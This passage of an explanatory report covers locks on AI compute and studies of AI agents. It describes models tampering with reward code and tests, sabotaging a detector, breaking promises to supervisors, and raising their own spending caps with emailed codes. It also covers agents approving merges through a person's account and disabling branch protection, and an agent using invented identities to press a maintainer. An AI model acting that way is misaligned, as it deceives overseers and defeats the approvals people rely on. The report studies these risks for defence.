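| Spending limit in the agent's software | The software blocks the payment | Change one rule |
| Licence check in a chip's firmware | The chip halts | Get the chip to accept other firmware |
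| Licence circuits spread through a chip | Essential parts of the chip stop working | Defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip |
| Encrypted program, or a card number the agent doesn't have | The information isn't there | Obtain the key or the number |

A spending limit is enforced only by a check. The agent's software can already make the payment, so anyone who removes the check has a working payment system. The firmware licence has the same weakness, although the signature on the firmware makes the check hard to remove.

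*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes moving the lock into the part of the chip that computes. Thousands of small *security blocks* each do a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence for that number alone, so an old licence won't work. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results come out wrong.

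Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success. Here an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the circuits next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of an H100. A block still contains a check, and someone who could edit circuits precisely enough could remove it. But they would have to do this thousands of times on every chip.

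A secret the system has never received gives the cleanest protection, because there is no check to remove. But the protection ends once somebody reveals the secret, so to make the dependence last, a designer has to keep changing what the system needs. Link's single-use payment credentials do this for purchases, and expiring licences would do it for chips.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known historical case. A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a weapon to keep it from working until someone enters the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries and wanted to ensure that nobody there could use them without the president's permission. The soldiers guarding a weapon might hold it for years, so a lock on the outside would have been of little use. Designers built later locks into the weapon's inner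 workings, so that someone trying to bypass the lock would be more likely to disable the weapon than to arm it.

The code can still be useless if the people in charge don't want the lock. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a well-known story that for 15 years the code against unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". The Air Force has disputed it, and missile launch codes are separate from the locks inside warheads. If the story is true, the lock failed because officers who cared more about a fast launch had in effect disabled it, not because of a flaw in the mathematics. A warhead is also easier to lock than an AI system, since it doesn't look for a way around its lock, talk to the people who hold the code or make copies of itself.

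### What a valid signature leaves open

Cryptography guarantees that someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature or read an encrypted message with any realistic amount of computing, provided the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. From a valid signature, the company can conclude that someone used the manager's key on this exact order, but not who used it or why.

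A thief with the key can sign anything, which for chips would mean issuing unlimited licences. To guard against this, Petrie recommends storing keys in special hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again, so the regulator also needs backups, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

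The real key holder may sign because of a misleading description or a threat, or without deciding anything. For example, Petrie's firmware design would let the regulator's computer sign approved owners' requests immediately to save them trouble. Every signature would be genuine, and the chips would still depend on the regulator's computer, but no person would be making decisions from week to week.

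Implementations have flaws that don't appear in the mathematics. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor that was meant to keep secrets even from the machine's owner. Researchers broke into it repeatedly, for instance by measuring side effects of its work or disturbing its power supply. Licensing also has simpler gaps. An owner who has saved ten one-week licences can keep working for ten weeks after the regulator stops issuing them, unless the regulator demands evidence that the owner has used up the old ones.

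Finally, a lock on one machine does not restrict a copy on another. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that a language model Meta had shared with researchers leaked within a week. Chips that people have already bought have no security blocks, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will run for years with limited guarantees or none. Better algorithms will make these old chips more useful. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large AI models improved at that rate, a job that needs 100 unlocked chips today would need about one chip five years from now.

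### Winning over a key holder

An agent that can't forge the manager's signature can ask for it more than once. Suppose each approach has a 1% chance of getting a signature that the manager shouldn't give, and that the approaches are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The chance that at least one of 100 approaches succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If two managers have to sign, and the agent has to win over both at the same time, each approach succeeds with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000:

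1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 1%

So a second key holder helps enormously, provided the two are independent of each other. They probably aren't. Both managers may read the same description, written by the same agent, and a lie good enough for one is likely to be good enough for the other. They may also have the same boss, the same deadline and the same software for viewing requests. If the second manager signs half of the bad orders that the first one signs, each approach succeeds 0.5% of the time, and most of the benefit is gone:

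| Who has to sign | One approach | 100 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 1% | 63% |
| Two independent managers | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any two of three independent managers | 0.03% | 3% |
| Two managers, where the second signs half of what the first wrongly signs | 0.5% | 39% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and AI agents have already tried to win approval by deception. But the table gives some idea of where to spend effort. Choosing key holders with different employers and separate sources of information is likely to help more than adding a third person from the same office. (Biologists face the same problem when they give engineered bacteria several independent locks.) The company could also limit the number of attempts. With five attempts instead of 100, even a single manager gives way only about 5% of the time. A manager who catches one misleading request will presumably read the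 next more carefully, although fatigue might make a manager less careful after ninety refusals.

### A lock's strength depends on its date

Cryptographers measure the strength of a lock by how much computing it would take to break it, and that amount changes over time. In RSA, a widely used system for signatures and encryption, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Researchers test RSA's strength by factoring published challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits (binary digits) from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice.

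Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number at the start of the month. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of that length is about as strong as a 74-bit key for ordinary secret-key encryption. Some reports credit Cognition's coding agent, Devin, but according to Scientific American, Lu seemingly didn't use AI, and Devin produced conflicting accounts. AI's role in the next record is not in doubt. In *RSA-896* (2026), Weis reports factoring an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one such chip running for 30 years.

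In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Is RSA broken?*, an unsigned tracking site, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the September record, which would come to roughly a trillion GPU-years by the same method.

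For now, anyone choosing a key can stay far ahead of attackers by making it longer, which takes little extra effort. But a key built into a chip's circuit can't be replaced, and the chip may be used for years, so its designer has to guess how strong attacks will be at the end of its life, when AI will be helping to find them. A new mathematical idea could also weaken a lock, however long its key. Christiano's box relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. By 1 December, a panel of cryptographers had published an initial assessment of findings by Anthropic on lattice cryptography. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that the result is theoretical and that the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai doesn't expect it to threaten today's encryption. To guard against surprises of this kind,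 Petrie proposes putting several types of security block in each chip, including some that compare long lists of secret bits instead of using cryptography.

### Privacy, power and cost

Licensing chips lets a regulator see who is computing and how much, and Aguirre expects people to object to this as surveillance. He replies that only a few large companies would have to report, that the regulator would see usage figures but not data or models, and that outsiders could inspect the software. This is a good answer for Petrie's basic licence, since a count of clock cycles reveals nothing about what a chip is working on. But that also means the regulator can't tell a dangerous training run from a weather forecast, and any licence that made this possible would have to reveal more.

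Whoever holds the keys holds a great deal of power. *FHE Can't Save Us* suggests that controlling the release of a superintelligent AI could be about as dangerous as the AI itself, and Ansari expects many governments to refuse chips that a foreign country could switch off. The usual reply is to divide the key. Aguirre would let a licence require signatures from some of a larger group of governors, and Petrie mentions two-thirds of the approved regulators. This makes the key harder to steal and harder for a single government to abuse. But if more parties must agree before a chip can run, fewer have to refuse to block it, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out who the signatories should be or what happens when one of them doesn't answer. Aguirre accepts that, within a country, licensing would look a lot like nationalizing computation, but thinks it would be much safer than a merger between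 the government and the leading AI companies.

The proposals vary so much in cost that it makes little sense to judge them together. Encrypting a whole AI model is impractical, while security blocks would take up half a percent of a chip. Running the licences needn't be expensive, and if each one lasts several days, a broken network connection won't stop anyone's work. Waiting for approval is the larger expense. A regulator that really examined each request might leave a data centre full of chips idle, which would give its owner a strong reason to ask for longer licences, automatic renewal or an exemption.

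## Whether trained systems pursue the signal instead of the task

In a 2017 experiment, training accidentally led a system to pursue the signal instead of the task. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and they used human judgments in place of a written scoring rule. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to success, and training rewarded the kind of behaviour they picked. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only looked as if it was holding the ball. The researchers then added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

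The people in this case gave their honest opinion of what they saw, but the hand still didn't grasp the ball. The program was far too simple to have any concept of fooling someone. Some positions of the hand happened to look good from the camera, and training made them more common. Training can therefore produce behaviour that misleads human judges without any intent in the system, but this case provides no evidence of whether a more capable system would mislead them knowingly.

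*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) tested whether a language model that learns milder forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a task where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials. The trained model had never been rewarded for such edits, so the tampering had carried over from milder cheating, though it happened rarely and the researchers had set out to teach the model to cheat.

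### Cheating learned in a company's own training tasks

Anthropic's next large study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers had a model read documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks they knew to be vulnerable. It learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways no one had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

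Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated on the tasks. The reward was the same either way, so the reward alone can't explain the sabotage. The model's understanding of what it was doing seems to have mattered a great deal. The tasks were real, but they were chosen for being vulnerable to cheating and the model was given hints, so the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this result.

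*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports similar learning in artificial settings. Language models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. One of the loopholes allowed reward tampering.

### When the grader and the user want different things

A model that cheats may be aiming at a high score, or it may have a habit that training strengthened, which would fit Turner's claim that trained systems don't seek reward. The two look the same on a coding test. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

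The method works like this:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it takes their contents as background knowledge.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the code.

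If the style is a compact way of building lists, the measure is

gap = (how often the model uses it when the grader likes it and users don't) − (how often the model uses it when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences have to conflict. In early tests where they didn't, models assumed that if one party liked a style the others would too, so a model that copied the grader's taste might only have been trying to please its user. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because some models recognized a prompt that included them as a test, and one chose the user's style because it thought graders would reward that choice.

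Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, its preference between them barely changed, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

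They then tried something more serious than coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
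| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late snapshot therefore broke its promises most often when it believed its developers wanted honesty, and it acknowledged the conflict in some of its written reasoning.

The 9% figure is more relevant to engineered dependence. The late snapshot kept its promises better than the early one as long as it believed it was being scored on honesty. A purchasing agent like this might wait for its manager every time, and the company could not tell from its record that it was waiting to earn the score. If the agent came to believe that the grader rewarded only finished orders, it might stop waiting, even though neither the manager nor the written policy had changed.

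The evidence is limited to a single training run, and the released version of o3 had further safety training. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The tasks were short, and the method took a lot of adjustment to get working, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret.

A separate comparison makes an accident less likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. Both had learned to cheat, so cheating is an unreliable guide to how strongly a model favours its grader. The group's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems' motives as still somewhat incoherent,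 and its *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward as one of several things that a trained model might pursue.

### An "accepted" label as permission

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can see how another's work fared. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem.

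Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The "accepted" label came from an automatic check that only ran the faulty test.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. Vaid told some of them, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Although these agents had a written rule stating what the developers wanted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group not given the sentence.

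Even so, these agents may not have been pursuing acceptance for its own sake. They often wrote that past acceptance suggested the approach was allowed. If they believed this, they were inferring what people want from the evidence, roughly as an assistance-game agent should, but giving too much weight to an automatic label and too little to an explicit instruction. Vaid notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour, and puts more trust in the experiments that changed only the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which is some evidence that the agents copied because they thought it was allowed.

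But 68% is still a lot of copying. When an AI reviewer read each submission, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. A rejected cheat still contains working code that other agents can copy. Similarly, if a company's agents share a log of purchase requests, recording one agent's attempt at a trick might teach it to all of them, even if the manager refused the request.

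A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did once it had been marked as accepted in the record.

The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. These models had already finished training, so much of the cheating came from the situation and stopped when the situation changed.

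Results also differed between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

### Why reward-seeking might spread during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

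A small calculation gives the idea, though it is much simpler than a real model of training. Suppose an AI can approach any task by using a skill specific to that kind of task, or by working out what the grader checks. Each specific skill starts with a strength of 100 and the general habit starts with a strength of 1. Every round of training strengthens the relevant skill by 10% and the general habit by 6%. After 100 rounds, split evenly between the kinds of task:

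| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Strength of each specific skill | Strength of the general habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,378,000 | 339 |
| 5 | 20 | 673 | 339 |
| 10 | 10 | 259 | 339 |
| 20 | 5 | 161 | 339 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row, so adding more kinds of task leaves less practice for each specific skill. The general habit gets practice in every round, and it overtakes the specific skills once there are 8 kinds of task. If it had started half as strong, it would have needed 19 kinds. *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of the same question, reports a similar result: reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still prevail if the training is varied enough.

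A commenter on *Physics of RL* objects that arithmetic also works across many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The objection is a good one, because varied training should strengthen any general habit, including reading the instructions carefully and doing what the user asked. Training favors a reward-seeking model over one with these habits only in environments where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. The account is therefore a warning about training on many tasks with careless scoring, which describes a lot of large-scale training.

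The habits a model has before reinforcement learning also matter. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, where a model tries its common habits more often and so is rewarded for them more often. If this holds for real models, developers have a considerable advantage if they instil good habits before reinforcement learning begins, but even a small initial tendency to game the grader may grow.

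### What the cheating rates measure

The widest published comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and measures how often each one cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

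Differences in ability don't explain that range. Gemini 4 Neon belongs to the same generation of leading models as GPT-6.2 Astra but cheated ten times as often, in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. Højmark and colleagues mention that when the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it recorded the highest cheating rate it had detected in any public model with its usual set-up. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a newer and stronger model clearly doesn't have to cheat more.

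Low rates should be read with some caution because, as *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. The late o3 snapshot raises the same problem, since it was very honest when it thought honesty would score well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning the answers but not from recognizing a test.

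The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thoroughly auditors look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that they cheated 33.0% of the time, while an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Forbidding cheating under threat of failure lowered the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still completed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. An explicit rule therefore greatly reduces cheating, but a company can't rely on it to prevent cheating entirely. NIST expects that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

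Cheating on a test is also different from attacking a human input. In nearly all of these studies, the signal came from a flawed automatic grader, and no person had refused anything. An agent that writes code to satisfy a faulty test resembles a purchasing agent that splits an order to stay under its spending limit. There is much less evidence about how often models go further and do the equivalent of forging the manager's approval. The robot hand did mislead real human judges, but not knowingly. The promise-breaking model deceived only a simulated supervisor.

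Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This looks more like carelessness or excess zeal than a pursuit of reward. User complaints also include both kinds of behavior. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of them, reward hacking in 6.0% and tampering with tests in 1.2%. The reports are unverified, and the real share of cheating could be higher because users are more likely to notice a deleted file than a doctored test. But an overeager agent can be just as bad for an approval gate, because it goes around the manager to get the job done. Agents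 in a UK safety test took unauthorized actions for the same reason, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This may have been harmless over-persistence, but OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

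In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on small things predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's 2025 study, in which the model that cheated also engaged in sabotage. Vaid's fresh agents mostly didn't inherit the habit of cheating, which is evidence that small cheating doesn't have to lead to worse behaviour. The results may differ because Anthropic's model learned to cheat in training, while Vaid's agents picked it up from a file they had just read.

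The section on high-stakes settings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on what the company's models can't do. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation. Such an argument needs to be checked again for every new model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change.

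### How the predictions fared

The pessimists' prediction that trained systems would pursue the signal wherever it differed from the task has held up well. This happened with a robot hand in 2017 and with language models in 2026, and it became more common during o3's training run. Their prediction that more capable systems would game their overseers more has held up less well, because some of the strongest models have the lowest rates of gaming. These low rates don't count against Cohen's theory, which allows for good behaviour from agents that people can still switch off. These studies report no case of an agent securing long-term control of its reward.

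Turner expected training to give models habits and values rather than a desire for reward. The early o3 snapshot and one of Redwood's two cheating models fit this reasonably well, because their beliefs about the grader only modestly affected their behavior. The late o3 snapshot fits it poorly. It now appears that reward-seeking varies from model to model and can increase with training, so neither side should treat the question as settled by the nature of reinforcement learning.

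Russell's approach predicts that an agent unsure of what people want will take their objections seriously. Nobody trained the models in these studies to be uncertain in this sense, so the studies don't test his proposal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, which is close to the behavior he wants, but it presumably learned to do this through ordinary training. The agents that trusted an "accepted" label over a written rule illustrate a difficulty for his approach, because an agent eager to learn what people want can still learn it from the wrong source.

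Researchers who work on the training process expected the amount of tampering to depend on what training rewards, and the evidence so far supports this. Rewarding models for passing tests by any means made them side with the grader more, and changing the instruction during the same training removed most of the sabotage. The large differences between developers are also easier to explain by training than by ability. The evidence does not yet include a leading model trained with decoupled approval or MONA, which would test whether removing the incentive works as well at full scale as it did in small experiments.

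Those who favour locks did not predict what agents pursue, since a lock is supposed to hold whether they pursue the signal or the task. The studies hardly test whether a lock would hold, because the agents could see the faulty test or edit the files that scored them. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would make a team of agents slightly dependent on tests they don't have. But a hidden test can still be a bad test, and a person who approves work after reading an agent's description of it may be checking even less.

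## Whether approval can be obtained without a person's judgement

A company sends large orders to a manager so that the manager will understand each one and decide whether it is a good idea. Its payment system can only check for something that usually comes with a decision, such as a click from the manager's account, a code from the manager's inbox or a signature from the manager's key. Anything that can produce the required click, code or signature could therefore spoof the manager's approval.

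*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in live use had some form of approval. The paper sets two conditions that an approval must meet before it protects anything. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already require the second for online purchases, where a customer's code works only for the amount and payee that the customer saw. Both conditions are necessary, but an approval can meet them even if a manager gave it without thinking.

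### Approvals that agents gave for a person

At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, approvals lost much of their meaning without anyone trying to get around them. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its product. It kept its code on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing software. GitHub would merge a change into the main version only after it had passed automatic tests and an account other than the author's had approved it.

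In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the startup's technical lead, checked whether the rule had held. It held for all 263 merges into the main version from 3 to 16 October 2026, not counting those made by an automatic updating program. But for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted from Manji's own account.

| Valid approval from | Account that opened the change | Merges |
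|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's account | Another engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

Over a slightly longer period, from 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 changes, and agents submitted all 86 approvals.

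By design, one agent reviewed a colleague's change, checked that the tests had passed and approved the change through Manji's account. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and the agent only passed it on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to an agent. Manji kept no record of which was which, and GitHub shows an approval by the technical lead in both cases. Nobody can now establish who decided on each of the 71 merges, so the figure is not a count of merges made without a human decision.

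The difference hardly matters to an auditor, because the rule was supposed to provide evidence that a second person was involved, and for these merges it provides none. In the 57 cases, there were signs that an agent had helped write the change and that an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record looks like one colleague approving another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the version of the product that customers use.

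The other 192 merges may not have depended on a person reading the changes either. One engineer told Manji that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides. A human still makes the decision, but as Manji points out, a person checking an agent's findings may not notice problems the agent missed.

Judgement can also be lost when a person does exercise it. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise look valid. The approval gate had no way to record that condition, so GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

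Manji's account could also change the approval rule, so the agents using it could too. In the five days before 3 October, agents repeatedly switched off the protection, merged a change and switched it back on, mostly under an emergency procedure for security fixes. Of the 59 merges in that period, 18 went ahead without a valid approval. Fourteen of these got one afterwards and four never did.

The study covers one startup with an engineering team of three, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Its author also directed the agents and manages the two engineers who answered questions about their reviews. Still, the study shows that a company can follow its approval rule perfectly and be unable to say whether a person decided anything. The same could happen wherever agents work through people's accounts.

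### Agents that raised their own spending caps

Manji had allowed the agents to submit approvals. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would also supply an approval that only their user was supposed to give. The test used a digital wallet for agents from the payments company Circle. The wallet has a spending cap, and raising it requires entering a one-time code that Circle emails to the user.

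The researchers gave agents access to the wallet and the inbox and asked them to pay three invoices of one cent each, under a daily cap of one cent. The agents worked unsupervised, but their instructions told them to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. Nobody suggested raising the cap, but nine of the ten models raised it in at least one of 20 runs. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to; it paid as much as the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices.

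In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its daily cap from one cent to five dollars, paid the three cents, then reported what it had done and offered to reverse it. It didn't hide anything from the user, so this looks more like the overeagerness that many users complain about in agents than like a plot. The gate still failed, because Circle received a correct code, which was supposed to mean that the user had agreed, but the user learned about the new cap only afterwards.

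Whether a model raised its cap varied from run to run and depended little on how capable the model was. An owner who watches an agent respect its cap for weeks might therefore conclude that the code enforces the cap, and then be surprised when a different model raises it or when the same model does so on a rare occasion.

In a second test, the agents also received an email urging them to raise the cap. The email had no clear effect overall, but two of the models raised the cap less often than when the idea was their own, because they took the email for an attack and went back to the user. In a third test, the agents were asked only to summarize the inbox, which contained fraudulent instructions to send money. Models from Qwen and DeepSeek often raised the cap and paid the attacker, while the GPT and Claude models and the newer of two Gemini models largely resisted.

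Breckenridge and colleagues told Circle about the results on 22 September, and report that the company then added a warning to its documentation. Circle now advises customers never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email, and to enter the code themselves. The researchers consider this sensible but note that it leaves the separation to users, who may well want one agent to handle both their email and their payments. Circle also describes a demonstration in which the builders of eight agents made it a rule that no agent could raise its own cap. None exceeded its cap, but a company's account of eight agents is weak evidence.

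### An attempt to deceive a human reviewer

In July 2026 an agent went further and tried to trick a real person into approving something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing agents' capabilities by having them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

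In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone questioned the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The conditions were unusual. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, which probably pushed it towards illegitimate ones. But agents sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

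Mythos 5 took these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but that is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the test, and its analysis so far has found mixed evidence.

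Even with these caveats, the incident is the clearest example so far of an agent that needed a person's approval and lied to try to get it. Careful reading stopped the attempt. Requiring a signature would not have, because the maintainer's approval would have been genuine. AISI is uneasy about this reliance on human vigilance, and says that in several cases the margin was narrow. The maintainer could also read the proposed code itself, whereas a manager who receives a purchase request may have little to go on except what the agent wrote.

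### Wrong answers that people find convincing

Training can make a model misleading even if the model never plans to deceive, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. This method rewards answers that people rate highly, so a wrong answer that people believe gets as much reward as a right one.

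In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong results that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models learned to pick out or make up evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people ran.

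The models were small by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so the figures don't carry over directly to a leading model judged by someone with more time. But the mechanism requires only judges who make mistakes and training that rewards whatever they approve.

To see what such a shift could do to a company, suppose a fifth of the purchasing agent's orders are bad, and the manager approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones:

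share of orders approved = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

share of approved orders that are bad = 0.06 / 0.78 = 8%

Now let the agent become 18 percentage points better at getting bad orders approved, and no better at choosing orders:

share of orders approved = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 82%

share of approved orders that are bad = 0.096 / 0.816 = 12%

The approval rate goes up, so the company might conclude that the agent had improved and give it more freedom.

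Decoupled approval wouldn't help much here, because a convincing wrong answer is self-aggrandizing: it raises only its own rating.

### Separate identities for agents

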